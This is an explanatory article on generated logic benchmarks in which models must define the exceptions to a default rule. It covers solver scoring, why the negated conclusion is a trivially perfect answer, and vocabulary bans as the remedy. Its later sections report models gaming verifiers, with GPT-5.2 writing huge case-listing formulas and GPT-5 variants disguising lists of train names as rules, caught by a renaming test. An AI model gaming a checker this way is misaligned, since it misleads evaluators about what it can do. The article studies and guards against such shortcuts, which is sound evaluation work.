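# Keeping trivial answers out of generated reasoning benchmarks by forbidding the predicates of the conclusion

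## The task: finding a rule for the exceptions to a default

A generated reasoning benchmark is a set of test problems for AI models that one computer program writes and another marks. In some of these benchmarks, the answer is a logical formula, which a solver checks against the conditions of the problem. A solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can hold together. A known weakness of these tests is that a formula can meet every condition and still reveal nothing about the ability under test. One remedy is to limit the vocabulary of the answer, in particular by forbidding the symbols that occur in the conclusion of the rule the problem is about.

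Serafim Batzoglou, an independent researcher, built this remedy into a benchmark of 600 problems about rules with exceptions in *ABD* (2026). Batzoglou posted the paper in February, and it appeared that July in the proceedings of KR, a knowledge representation conference in Lisbon.

### Defaults and abnormality

"Birds fly" is a useful rule even though penguins do not fly. Logicians call such a rule a default, which means it holds for everything it covers except the exceptions. Antoniou's tutorial on default reasoning gives an example from German law, under which the state usually expels foreigners who have committed a crime, unless they are political refugees. This exception has its own description, "political refugee", and anyone who knows that description can apply the rule.

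Formal work on defaults dates from around 1980. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treated the conclusions of defaults as beliefs that later observations may overturn. John McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), started from the problem that nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a plan. A rowing boat will take someone across a river if it has oars, the oars are unbroken, the boat does not leak, and so on without end. McCarthy combined the rule that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it with the conjecture that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts at hand.

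The abnormality predicate came a few years later. McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, introduced a single predicate *ab*, for "abnormal", and wrote the rule about birds so that a bird flies unless it is abnormal in respect of flight. In simplified form:

bird(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → flies(x)

The sign ∧ stands for "and", ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then". On its own, this rule proves very little. In an example from TU Dresden's lecture slides *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017), ordinary logic cannot prove that a bird named Tweety flies, because Tweety could be abnormal. McCarthy's method, circumscription, therefore assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. McCarthy wrote the exceptions by hand, adding axioms that make ostriches and penguins abnormal with respect to flight. In ABD those axioms are not given, and the task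 is to find something to replace them.

That makes the task one of abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to a hypothesis that would explain it, as a doctor reasons from symptoms to a disease. Poole (1989), in *Explanation and Prediction*, defined abduction exactly. Given a set of facts and a set of possible hypotheses, an explanation of an observation is a selection of the hypotheses that is consistent with the facts and, together with them, implies the observation. Poole remarked that in diagnosis the hypotheses may be assumptions of normality and abnormality. ABD keeps that idea, but instead of Poole's statements about particular objects, it requires one general formula that picks out the abnormal objects in several separate situations.

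### Worlds and rules

A predicate is a symbol for a property of an object, such as Q(x), or for a relation between objects, such as R(x,y). ABD uses two properties, P and Q, and two relations, R and S. None of them means anything outside the problem. One can picture R(x,y) as an R-arrow from x to y. Formulas may also contain the quantifiers ∃y ("there is an object y such that") and ∀y ("for every object y").

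A world is a small set of objects with a list of which predicates hold of which objects. Worlds in ABD have 9 to 12 objects, with names such as a0 and a1, and the generator assigns predicates to them largely at random. In most of the benchmark, P holds of 20 to 60 percent of the objects in a world, and R holds of 12 to 25 percent of the ordered pairs.

Each problem has one default rule of the form

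∀x ( φ(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → ψ(x) )

Here φ(x) is the antecedent, the condition that triggers the rule, and ψ(x) is the consequent, the rule's conclusion. Batzoglou uses seven such rules.

| Rule | Antecedent φ(x) | Consequent ψ(x) | Consequent in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | ∃y (R(x,y) ∧ P(y)) | Q(x) | x has Q |
| T2 | ∃y (R(x,y) ∧ P(y)) | ∃z (S(x,z) ∧ Q(z)) | some S-arrow from x leads to an object with Q |
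| T3 | ∃y (S(x,y) ∧ P(y)) | ∃z (R(x,z) ∧ Q(z)) | some R-arrow from x leads to an object with Q |
| T4 | ∃y (R(x,y) ∧ P(y)) | ∃u (S(x,u) ∧ ∀v (R(u,v) → P(v))) | some S-arrow from x leads to an object whose R-arrows all lead to objects with P |
| T5 | ∃y (R(x,y) ∧ P(y)) | ∀z (S(x,z) → Q(z)) | every S-arrow from x leads to an object with Q |
| T6 | P(x) | ∃y R(x,y) | x has at least one R-arrow |
| T7 | P(x) | ∀y (R(x,y) → Q(y)) | every R-arrow from x leads to an object with Q |

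A violator is an object that satisfies the antecedent but not the consequent, like a bird that does not fly. Every violator breaks the default unless Ab is true of it.

### What the model receives and returns

The model receives the default rule, a few worlds (the prompt worlds), and two lists of predicates, those its answer may mention and those it may not. It gets one attempt. The instructions contain a small worked example, but no solved problem from the benchmark itself. The model must return an exception rule α(x), which is a formula that defines Ab, and a one-sentence description in English. The formula may refer to x and, through quantifiers, to other objects, but it may not mention Ab or name objects, so "x is a3 or a7" is not allowed.

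One problem that Batzoglou prints in full has rule T2 and six worlds, and its answer may use only the predicates P and R. The table below covers three of those worlds. An object named a0 in one world is unrelated to a0 in another. The last two columns show a test of a short candidate, α(x) = R(x,x), under which an object is abnormal if it has an R-arrow to itself.

| World | Objects that satisfy the antecedent | Violators | Objects that R(x,x) exempts | Does the default now hold? |
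|---|---|---|---|---|
| W2 | a0, a5, a6, a7 | a0, a5 | a0, a5 | yes |
| W3 | a0, a3, a5 | a0 | a0, a8 | yes |
| W4 | a3, a4 | a3 | a0, a8, a9 | no, a3 still breaks it |

The candidate fits W2 perfectly, but it exempts one object too many in W3 and misses the only violator in W4. A model that looked only at W2 would have mistaken a coincidence for a pattern, so each problem contains several worlds and requires one formula for all of them.

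### Validity, cost, gap and size

Batzoglou marks an answer with Z3, a solver that can handle these problems exactly because the worlds are finite. Write Θ for the default rule and Θ[Ab ↦ α] for the same rule with α(x) in place of Ab(x). An exception rule is valid on a world W if the repaired default is consistent with the facts of W:

SAT( Θ[Ab ↦ α] ∧ Facts(W) )

When the facts are complete, this means that the repaired default is true in W. The rule solves the problem only if it is valid on every prompt world, so R(x,x) fails.

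The cost of an exception rule is the number of objects that it declares abnormal. With D(W) for the objects of W:

cost(α, W) = the number of objects a in D(W) for which α(a) is true

The cost on a whole problem is the sum over its worlds. To judge whether a cost is high, the solver computes a lower bound, the size of the smallest set of objects that would repair the default if Ab could be true of any objects at all:

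OptCost(W) = min |A|, over all sets A ⊆ D(W) for which Θ[Ab ↦ A] holds in W

With complete facts the smallest such set is just the set of violators, since they all need an exemption and nothing else does. The gap of a valid rule is its excess over this bound:

Gap(α) = Σ over W of ( cost(α, W) − OptCost(W) )

Batzoglou usually reports the gap per world. Suppose a model answers the problem above with ∃y (R(x,y) ∧ P(y)). This is the default's antecedent, so it exempts everything the default applies to. On the three worlds in the table, the rule is valid and makes 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 exceptions. The lower bound is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the gap is 5, or about 1.7 needless exceptions per world.

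There may be no sensible formula that achieves a gap of zero. The lower bound allows a different choice of objects in each world, with no formula needed to describe them, whereas the model has to cover every world with one formula in a limited vocabulary. Batzoglou therefore calls the bound conservative, because the gap overstates how far an answer falls short of the best available rule. But in worlds this small, a very long formula can often match the bound by handling objects case by case, so Batzoglou also records formula size.

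Formula size is the number of nodes in the parsed formula. Every operator, predicate and occurrence of a variable counts as one. A quantifier counts as two, one for itself and one for the variable it introduces. R(x,x) has size 3. The formula ∃y (R(x,y) ∧ P(y)) has size 8: two for the quantifier, one for "and", three for R(x,y) and two for P(y). The instructions to the model rank validity first, few exceptions second and a small formula third.

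### When some facts are missing

In 195 of the 600 problems, the worlds are complete, and any unlisted fact is false. Batzoglou calls this regime full observation. In the other problems, the generator hides some R-facts and S-facts and identifies which ones are hidden. P and Q are always visible. A completion is one way of filling in the hidden facts, and the two remaining regimes differ in which completions count.

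Under partial observation, α is valid on W if the repaired default holds in at least one completion of W. For example, if nobody knows whether a certain bird flies, a model may count it as flying and leave it off the list of exceptions. The cost of α is the smallest number of exceptions across the completions in which the repaired default holds. The lower bound also uses the most favourable completion.

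Under skeptical observation, the exception rule must work for every completion. The bird might turn out not to fly, so the rule must cover that case too. The cost is the largest number of exceptions in any completion, and the lower bound is the largest OptCost across completions.

These conditions are hard to check by hand. In the partial-observation problem that Batzoglou prints, each world has 15 hidden facts and therefore 32,768 completions. The solver treats the hidden facts as open variables and searches for a completion in which the repaired default holds, rather than going through the completions one at a time. In the skeptical regime, it searches for a completion in which the default fails, and the rule is valid if there is none.

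| Observation | Problems | Prompt worlds per problem (mean) | Objects per world | Default rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 195 | 9.0 | 9–11 | T1–T5 |
| Partial | 243 | 8.3 | 9–11 | T1–T5 |
| Skeptical | 162 | 6.0 | 10–12 | T1–T7 |

Each problem also comes with five holdout worlds that the model never sees. Batzoglou tests the model's rule on them afterwards. The generator typically starts with an exception rule from a library of templates, called the planted rule, and builds worlds in which it is valid. The planted rule is a reference point, so a model may answer with a different formula, and some models find rules that need fewer exceptions.

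### What a solver can and cannot check

Batzoglou argues that benchmarks that put logic problems into English can confuse skill in logic with expectations about language. For example, a model may answer a question about penguins by recalling facts about them, without any inference. This test avoids that problem because nobody has expectations about R-arrows. There is also no dispute about what a question means or whether an answer is right, and the generator can always produce another world. However, the worlds must stay small enough for the solver, and Batzoglou limits the paper's claims to small finite worlds of this kind.

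Because checking is exact, the solver also accepts any formula that meets the formal conditions, however the model arrived at it and whether or not it contains an insight. Validity alone is not a useful test, because a formula that is true of everything, such as P(x) ∨ ¬P(x) ("x has P or does not"), makes every object abnormal and so repairs any default. The instructions describe this answer as valid but wasteful. Counting exceptions guards against it, since it produces 9 to 12 exceptions in every world. But the count is also a formal condition, so an answer without any insight can still satisfy it.

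A shortcut here is a way to reach a passing answer without using the ability the test is meant to measure. ABD measures the ability to find a property that the violators share across worlds and that can replace a list of them. An answer can differ from the planted rule without being a shortcut. If the problem is to describe the exceptions to "birds fly", then "birds that do not fly" is a shortcut. It covers every exception and no other bird, and it reduces the default to the statement that birds fly unless they don't. McCarthy noticed in 1980 that such statements are empty. Taken literally, the rule that a tool will do its job unless something prevents it seems to mean only that the tool will do its job unless it won't. In ABD's notation, this kind of answer is the violation formula, φ(x) ∧ ¬ψ(x), which a model can copy from the default rule without looking at any world.

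## Why the negated conclusion is a perfect answer

The violation formula, φ(x) ∧ ¬ψ(x), is valid on every world and exempts only the objects that need an exemption, so no exception rule can score better. This is why a benchmark of this kind needs a limit on vocabulary as well as a good scoring rule.

### The proof for complete worlds

Take a world W with no hidden facts, and write V(W) for the set of its violators. Once a model's rule α(x) replaces Ab(x), the default becomes

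∀x ( φ(x) ∧ ¬α(x) → ψ(x) )

An "if … then" statement fails for an object only when the condition holds and the conclusion does not. This one therefore fails for an object that satisfies φ, does not satisfy ψ and has no exemption under α. Such an object is a violator that α misses. With α(W) for the set of objects that α exempts, and ⊆ for "is contained in":

α is valid on W if and only if V(W) ⊆ α(W)

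The lower bound OptCost(W) is the number of violators, so the gap of a valid rule on W is the number of non-violators it exempts.

Now let α be the violation formula. It is true of exactly the violators, so α(W) = V(W). It is valid because it covers every violator, and its gap is zero because it exempts no other object. The argument does not depend on how many objects W has or which predicates hold of them, so the result holds for every complete world.

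The converse also holds. If a rule is valid on W with a gap of zero, it exempts exactly the violators, just as the violation formula does. A rule that is perfect on every possible complete world therefore exempts the same objects as the violation formula in every such world, so the two are equivalent.

Substituting the formula into the default shows what this perfect answer does to the rule. The default becomes

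φ(x) ∧ ¬( φ(x) ∧ ¬ψ(x) ) → ψ(x)

An object that satisfies φ and is not a violator satisfies both φ and ψ, so this simplifies to

φ(x) ∧ ψ(x) → ψ(x)

That is true whatever φ and ψ mean.

### An example with five objects

Rule T1 says that an object with an R-arrow to an object with P normally has Q. Consider a world with objects a to e and these facts:

- P holds of b.
- R-arrows run from a, c and d to b.
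- Q holds of a and d.
- One S-arrow runs from c to e.

The antecedent is true of a, c and d. Of these, only c lacks Q, so it is the one violator and the lower bound is 1. The table compares four exception rules.

| Exception rule | Objects it exempts | Valid? | Cost | Gap | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬Q(x) | b, c, e | yes | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Violation formula: ∃y (R(x,y) ∧ P(y)) ∧ ¬Q(x) | c | yes | 1 | 0 | 12 |
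| Antecedent rule: ∃y (R(x,y) ∧ P(y)) | a, c, d | yes | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| ∃z S(x,z) | c | yes | 1 | 0 | 5 |

On this world alone, the best answer is ∃z S(x,z), "x has an S-arrow". It costs no more than the violation formula and is less than half the size. Suppose the problem also includes a second world, identical except that its one S-arrow runs from a to e. The violator is still c, but ∃z S(x,z) exempts a instead, so the default fails there. The other three rules do not mention S, so they exempt the same objects in both worlds and remain valid. Over the two worlds, the violation formula costs 2, which equals the lower bound, while ¬Q(x) and the antecedent rule cost 6 each.

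Even so, ∃z S(x,z) is the kind of answer the benchmark is designed to elicit. Batzoglou uses it to illustrate the task with two prompt worlds under T1, where the violator has an S-arrow in both. This one rule repairs both worlds, using a feature that the default doesn't mention. Under the repaired default, an object has Q if it has an R-arrow to an object with P and has no S-arrow. This is a real claim because it is true in some worlds and false in others.

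Batzoglou's example of a trivial answer is ¬Q(x), which differs from the violation formula. Under T1, ¬Q(x) is valid because every violator lacks Q, but it also exempts objects to which the default never applied, such as b and e. In fully and partially observed problems, the generator gives Q to between 20 and 60 percent of the objects, so ¬Q(x) exempts roughly four to eight objects in a world of ten. The lower bound in fully observed problems averages about 1.3 per prompt world. Counting exceptions is therefore enough to show that ¬Q(x) exempts more objects than necessary. Adding the antecedent removes all the unnecessary exceptions, so counting can no longer identify the answer as trivial.

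### Conclusions with quantifiers

Of the seven rules, only T1 has just Q(x) as its conclusion. For the others, the negated conclusion negates the whole consequent, including its quantifier. Under T2, for example, the consequent is that some S-arrow from x leads to an object with Q. Its negation is that no S-arrow from x leads to an object with Q, regardless of whether x itself has Q.

In the five-object world, the only S-arrow leads to e, which lacks Q, so no object satisfies the consequent of T2. The three objects that satisfy the antecedent, a, c and d, therefore all violate T2. The violation formula for T2 exempts exactly these three. The rule ¬Q(x) instead exempts b, c and e, so it misses a and d and is not valid. Under T4 and T6, ¬Q(x) is even further from the negated conclusion, because Q does not occur in those rules.

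The table gives the negated consequent for each rule, along with the size of the full violation formula. The sign ∨ stands for "or".

| Rule | Negated consequent ¬ψ(x) | In words | Size of φ(x) ∧ ¬ψ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | ¬Q(x) | x lacks Q | 12 |
| T2 | ¬∃z (S(x,z) ∧ Q(z)) | no S-arrow from x leads to an object with Q | 18 |
| T3 | ¬∃z (R(x,z) ∧ Q(z)) | no R-arrow from x leads to an object with Q | 18 |
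| T4 | ∀u (¬S(x,u) ∨ ∃v (R(u,v) ∧ ¬P(v))) | every S-arrow from x leads to an object with an R-arrow to something without P | 25 |
| T5 | ∃z (S(x,z) ∧ ¬Q(z)) | some S-arrow from x leads to an object without Q | 18 |
| T6 | ¬∃y R(x,y) | x has no R-arrow | 9 |
| T7 | ∃y (R(x,y) ∧ ¬Q(y)) | some R-arrow from x leads to an object without Q | 12 |

A model can copy the consequent and put "not" in front instead of working these out. The only complication is that the instructions do not allow → in an answer, so for T4, T5 and T7 the model has to write "if A then B" as "not A, or B".

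### Worlds with hidden facts

Hiding facts does not stop the violation formula from being a perfect answer. The formula can be true of different objects in different completions, and in each completion it is true of exactly the objects that violate the default there. The repaired default therefore holds in every completion, which is enough for both regimes.

The costs match the lower bounds too, since both come down to counting violators. Write W^C for the world W with its hidden facts filled in according to completion C. In the partial regime, the cost of the violation formula is the number of violators in the most favourable completion:

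cost = min over C of |V(W^C)| = OptCost

In the skeptical regime, the least favourable completion determines both quantities:

cost = max over C of |V(W^C)| = OptCost

In the five-object world, for example, suppose we don't know whether there are R-arrows from c to b and from e to b. Neither c nor e has Q, so each is a violator if its arrow exists. Of the four completions, one has no violators, one has only c, one has only e, and one has both. The violation formula's cost and the lower bound are both 0 under partial observation and both 2 under skeptical observation.

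In an appendix, Batzoglou defines the skeptical lower bound differently. The solver must choose a single set of exempt objects before anyone fills in the hidden facts, and that set has to repair the default in every completion, so it must contain each object that is a violator in at least one completion. This bound is never smaller than the one in the main text, and for some defaults it would be larger. For example, if one hidden fact makes *a* a violator when true and *b* a violator when false, every completion has one violator and the main text's bound is 1, but a set chosen in advance needs both objects, so the appendix's bound is 2. The violation formula would exempt only one object in each completion. Its gap would be −1, and the appendix's bound would not be a true lower bound on what a formula can achieve.

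This cannot happen with ABD's seven rules. Only R-facts and S-facts are ever hidden, and under each rule, extra arrows of one kind either only create violators or only remove them. Under T2, for example, an extra R-arrow can trigger the default for an object, while an extra S-arrow can only help the object satisfy the consequent. Making all the hidden R-facts true and all the hidden S-facts false therefore produces every possible violator in a single completion, and these violators are exactly the objects that the appendix's set must contain. T4 is the only rule that mentions R on both sides, but there too, extra R-arrows only create violators, either by triggering the default or by leading to objects without P, which makes the consequent fail. The two definitions therefore give the same number for T1 to T7, and the violation formula has a gap of zero under both.

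### Is it simply the correct answer?

One could argue that a formula that repairs every world with the fewest possible exceptions is a legitimate answer, and that the benchmark should accept it. Batzoglou's account of the task partly supports this, because it does not require a model to recover the planted rule.

The instructions to the model contain an answer of this kind. For the full and partial regimes, Batzoglou illustrates the task with a toy default, "objects with P normally have Q", and gives the sample answer P(x) ∧ ¬Q(x), which is the default's violation formula. A note warns that the example assumes both predicates are available. For the skeptical regime, the sample answer is P(x), the default's antecedent rule, on the grounds that an object whose Q-fact is hidden might lack Q. But P(x) ∧ ¬Q(x) would also be valid there, and both answers have a worst-case cost of 2 in the toy world.

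Under circumscription, an older logic of defaults, the reply is also a correct statement of which objects are abnormal. As McCarthy defined it in *The Formalism of Circumscription*, a section of his 1980 paper, circumscription makes Ab true only of the objects that have to be abnormal. In a complete world those are the violators, so given only the default and the facts, Ab is equivalent to the violation formula.

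A grader can infer little from the negated conclusion. Copying it from the default takes some command of logical notation, and a weak model might fail. But the formula isn't evidence that the model found a property the violators share, or that it didn't, since a model that searched hard would return the same formula as one that copied.

This formula is also less useful in practice than an independent description of the exceptions. Suppose someone knows that a new object has an R-arrow to an object with P, and wants to know whether it has Q. If the exceptions are the objects with an S-arrow, they can check for an S-arrow and, finding none, conclude that the object has Q. If the exceptions are the objects that satisfy the antecedent and lack Q, they need to know whether the object has Q before applying the default, so the default can never provide new information about Q. ABD's scoring does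 not penalise this circularity, since Q is always visible and the test requires no predictions.

Philosophers have long disputed the same problem in scientific laws. A *ceteris paribus* law holds "other things being equal", such as the law that prices rise with demand if supply stays constant. Critics argue that "All Fs are Gs, ceteris paribus" may amount to no more than "All Fs are Gs, unless not", a charge included in the PhilPapers website's overview, *ceteris paribus laws*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* treats this as a question of whether such laws have any non-trivial content that observation could test. One answer is that they do, provided that something other than the failure of the law explains each exception. Asking for an exception rule that avoids the vocabulary of the conclusion is only a rough formal version of that condition, because R-arrows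 and S-arrows have no meaning and cannot explain anything.

### Why better testing does not remove it

To rule out a formula, a benchmark designer would normally add a world in which it does badly, such as the second five-object world for ∃z S(x,z). Such a world has to contain either a violator that the formula misses or a non-violator that it exempts. No such world exists for the violation formula, because it exempts exactly the violators in every world. If Q in the example held of a and c instead of a and d, the violator would be d, and the formula would exempt d. ABD's generator adds worlds to rule out a prepared list of rival formulas, and it accepts a problem only when it has ruled out all of them. If the violation formula were on that list, no added world could rule it out, and the generator would never accept a problem.

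Adding worlds can make the violation formula more attractive. Each new world may eliminate rules like ∃z S(x,z), which depend on a regularity that holds only in some worlds. With complete facts, only the violation formula and its rewordings are perfect on every possible world, as the converse above shows. A designer who kept adding arbitrary worlds and required a gap of zero would eventually accept only those formulas.

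The five holdout worlds do not rule out the violation formula either, because it fits all worlds by definition. They catch only rules that fit the prompt worlds by accident.

A stricter limit on exceptions would not exclude the violation formula either, because no valid rule has fewer. The formula would even have fewer exceptions on average than the generator's own planted rule. It matches the lower bound exactly, while the planted rule, according to Batzoglou's figures for the prompt worlds, exceeds that bound by a mean of 0.51 exceptions per world under full observation, 0.48 under partial and 0.69 under skeptical.

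Limiting formula size would not reliably exclude the violation formula. Batzoglou sorts formulas into those with fewer than 15 nodes, those with 15 to 29, and those with 30 or more, and associates the largest with case listing. The violation formulas for the seven rules have between 9 and 25 nodes, so none is in the largest group. A tighter limit would also exclude good answers. In one skeptical problem under T1 that Batzoglou prints, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 exempted the objects that have P and at least one R-arrow, and whose R-arrows all lead to objects with P. That rule has a gap of zero on the prompt worlds and is valid on all the holdout worlds. It has 18 nodes and the violation formula has 12, so any size limit that allows the rule also allows the violation formula.

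Banning the violation formula and having the solver check for equivalent formulas would not be enough. A model could add a clause that rarely matters, such as "or x has both an R-arrow and an S-arrow to itself". The new formula would pass the check because it is not equivalent to the violation formula, but it is still valid on every world and makes a needless exception only for the occasional object with both arrows. Such variants are endless, so no list of banned formulas could be complete.

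Under T1, however, every such variant still needs the symbol Q to express that x lacks Q. If the answer may not contain Q, a model cannot write the negated conclusion in any form. ABD therefore restricts the language of the answer by putting predicates from the conclusion on each problem's forbidden list.

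## Long formulas that describe the objects one by one

Even when Q is forbidden in answers, a model can single out the objects that lack Q by their other features. Suppose the only violator in one world is the only object there with an R-arrow to itself, and the only violator in another is the only object that no arrow points to. A model can use case listing, which means describing each of these objects and joining the two descriptions with "or". The formula fits the given worlds exactly, but it doesn't describe a pattern that the violators share.

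### What the allowed predicates can tell apart

Whether a formula can single out an object depends on the symmetries of the world. A symmetry, or automorphism, exchanges objects in a way that leaves all the allowed facts unchanged. More exactly, it is a one-to-one mapping h from the objects of a world onto themselves such that P(a) holds exactly when P(h(a)) holds, R(a,b) holds exactly when R(h(a),h(b)) holds, and likewise for every other allowed predicate. For a single finite world and a set X of its objects:

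some formula without names picks out X if and only if h(X) = X for every automorphism h

One half of this holds because a formula without names can distinguish objects only by the allowed facts. Since h changes none of those, the formula is true of an object a exactly when it is true of h(a). For the other half, a model could describe the entire world by writing that there are n different objects y₁ to yₙ and no others, and stating which allowed facts hold among them and which fail. It could then add, for instance, "x = y₃". The resulting formula is true of the third object and of any object that a symmetry maps it to. Joining one such formula for each member of X with "or" gives a formula for X.

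*BP Completeness*, a text on database theory, states the same condition for the relations that a first-order query can extract from a database. The condition implies that forbidding the symbol Q does not always prevent a formula from expressing Q. If no symmetry of the allowed facts maps an object that has Q to one that lacks it, some formula expresses Q in that world without using the symbol.

The five-object world used earlier shows both possibilities. Objects a, c and d each have an R-arrow to b, the only object with P, and only c violates T1, because it lacks Q. Suppose an answer may use P, R and S but not Q. If there are no S-arrows, the allowed facts don't distinguish a, c and d, so any rule that exempts c also exempts a and d. Every valid rule then exempts at least three objects, although the lower bound is 1. If the only S-arrow goes from c to e, a and d are still interchangeable,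 but "x has an S-arrow" exempts c alone.

### One formula for several worlds

A problem has several worlds, and one formula must pick out the chosen set in each of them. Such a formula exists exactly when every isomorphism among the worlds carries chosen objects to chosen objects. An isomorphism is a mapping like h, but it may also lead from one world to another. To build the formula, a model can put before each world's description a test that is true only in worlds with the same structure.

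With complete facts, this gives the lowest cost that any formula in the allowed vocabulary can achieve. An object needs an exemption whenever some isomorphism carries it to a violator, in its own world or another one:

lowest cost = Σ over W of the number of objects in W that some isomorphism carries to a violator in a prompt world

No answer can avoid the gap between this number and the solver's lower bound. For example, an earlier section paired the five-object world with a copy in which the S-arrow runs from a to e instead of from c to e. Without Q, the two worlds have the same structure, with the roles of a and c swapped. A shared rule that exempts c in both worlds must therefore also exempt a and d in both, which makes 6 exemptions against a lower bound of 2. The antecedent rule makes exactly 6, so once Q is forbidden, no answer to this pair can make fewer.

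Now change the second world so that S-arrows run from both a and d to e, and e has an R-arrow to itself. The violator is still c. In the first world c is the object with an S-arrow, while in the second it is the one object the default applies to that has none. No common pattern is apparent, but this formula has a gap of zero:

( ∃y R(y,y) ∧ ∃y (R(x,y) ∧ P(y)) ∧ ¬∃z S(x,z) ) ∨ ( ¬∃y R(y,y) ∧ ∃z S(x,z) )

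The formula has 33 nodes. One part, ∃y R(y,y) ("some object has an R-arrow to itself"), does not mention x, so it has the same truth value for every object in a world. It is true in the second world and false in the first, so it switches the formula between two unrelated descriptions of c. In a new world, we have no reason to expect it to select the right description, or to expect either description to fit the violators.

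### Why random worlds leave room for it

Symmetries block case listing, but random worlds of about ten objects rarely have them. Suppose that P holds of each object with probability 0.4 and R of each ordered pair with probability 0.2, all independently. Two given objects are interchangeable only if they agree on P and on 18 comparisons of R-facts: eight for arrows to the other objects, eight for arrows from them, one for arrows to themselves and one for the arrows between the two. They agree on P with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 and on each R-comparison with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. The chance that a given pair is interchangeable is therefore

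0.52 × 0.68¹⁸ ≈ 0.0005

A world has 45 pairs, so on average about 0.02 of them are interchangeable. That rises to about 0.3 if R holds of only 12 percent of the ordered pairs, the low end for most of ABD. But only pairs of a violator and a non-violator raise the cost, and allowing S adds another 18 comparisons. This is why a long enough formula can so often match the solver's lower bound.

Describing a whole ten-object world in P and R would take roughly 640 nodes and would break ABD's instructions, which allow models only y, z and w as names for further variables. But the whole description is seldom necessary, since one or two unusual features usually identify both the world and its violator. In ABD, the valid formulas from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 average 66 nodes.

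### Case listing in a benchmark of labelled concepts

In *INDUCTION*, a companion benchmark to ABD presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Batzoglou (2026) measured how well such formulas carry over to new worlds. Its worlds use the same four predicates as ABD but have no default rule. Instead, each object has a label that shows whether an unknown concept T applies to it, and the model must write a formula for T in terms of P, Q, R, S and equality. T itself is not in the output language. If it were, the two-node formula T(x) would perfectly answer every problem that asks only for a match with the labels.

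The main set has 375 problems, each with four to ten complete worlds, and a formula must match every label in every world. Another 200 problems add two or three contrasting worlds, and the formula must get at least one label wrong in each of these. In another 200, some facts are hidden, and a formula passes if it matches the labels in at least one completion of each world.

For each problem in the main set, the generator labels random worlds with a planted formula and tries to rule out simpler explanations. It keeps a pool of about 1,500 rival formulas, including short ones and slightly altered copies of planted formulas. It adds a new world to the problem only if that world eliminates at least one rival that has fitted all the worlds so far. The generator then rejects the problem if the labels match a single predicate, a part of the planted formula, or any combination of predicates without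 quantifiers. The contrasting worlds are meant to eliminate rivals that survive all the ordinary worlds. In each contrasting world, at least one such rival matches the labels exactly and therefore fails.

These filters work against short formulas and known rivals, but they cannot rule out every long list of cases, and models found many. GPT-5.2 solved 43.7 percent of the main problems, but more than half of its correct formulas exceeded the planted one by over 25 nodes, despite instructions to prefer simpler formulas and avoid splitting into cases. On one problem, the planted formula had 15 nodes and GPT-5.2 returned a correct one of 370. On a problem with contrasting worlds, the planted formula had 16 nodes and GPT-5.2 returned a correct one of 539.

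A shorter example shows how these answers work. In one problem with hidden facts, the planted concept applies to x if every object joined to x by S-arrows in both directions has both P and Q. GPT-5.2 gave a formula of 92 nodes with three cases:

- If some object has P, Q and an S-arrow to itself, x qualifies if it has Q and either has P or lacks an S-arrow to itself.
- Failing that, if some object with P has an R-arrow to itself, x qualifies if no R-arrow reaches it.
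- Otherwise, x qualifies if it has Q, no S-arrow to itself and no R-arrow to an object with Q.

The problem has three worlds.

Batzoglou tested whether long formulas capture the concept by generating five new worlds for each problem in the main set and labelling them with the planted formula. The table shows the share of new worlds in which a model's formula matched every label, counting only formulas that had solved the original problem.

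| Model | At most one node longer than the planted formula | Longer than that |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 97.6% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.6% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.6% | 24.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.7% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.6% | 73.3% |

Two things could exaggerate this difference. The short group includes answers identical to the planted formula, which match the new worlds by construction, and long answers may come mostly from hard problems. Batzoglou therefore compared different models' correct answers to the same problem and left out exact copies of the planted formula. Compact answers still matched 86.9 percent of the new worlds, while answers more than 25 nodes larger than the planted formula matched 12.5 percent. The compact answer did better on 92 percent of these problems and worse on 3 percent.

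A short formula can still fail to capture the concept. On the problems with contrasting worlds, GPT-5.4's formulas that were close in size to the planted one matched only 12.1 percent of new ordinary worlds, compared with 1.9 percent for its longer formulas. Several short formulas fit the worlds in those problems, so a model can find one other than the planted formula.

### Lists of names and the renaming test

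If answers may name objects, a model can use a cruder kind of listing. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied this on SLR-Bench, a set of 1,000 tasks about trains. Each task describes the trains' cars and labels every train as eastbound or westbound, and the model must write a rule for the eastbound trains, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". A simple checker tests only whether the answer gives each train the right label, so "train0 is eastbound, train3 is eastbound" also passes. Some models disguised the list as a rule. For example, GPT-5 wrote that a train is eastbound if it has any of the cars in a list of names running from car0_1 to car10_1.

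To detect both forms, Helff and colleagues use what they call isomorphic perturbation testing. They rename every train and car, keep properties such as colours, and check the model's original answer against the renamed task. The rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names fails. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original task and fails the renamed one.

The table shows results for the 250 hardest tasks. The last column counts shortcuts as solved tasks, which gives the score that a checker that looks only at labels would have reported.

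| Model | Solved after renaming | Shortcuts | Score from labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | about 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | about 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | about 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | about 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | about 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 1% |

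GPT-5 nano found a real rule in only 3 percent of these tasks, but without the renaming test it would have ranked well above GPT-5. Across all models, about 460 shortcuts came from the harder ten of the benchmark's twenty levels and about 40 from the easier ten.

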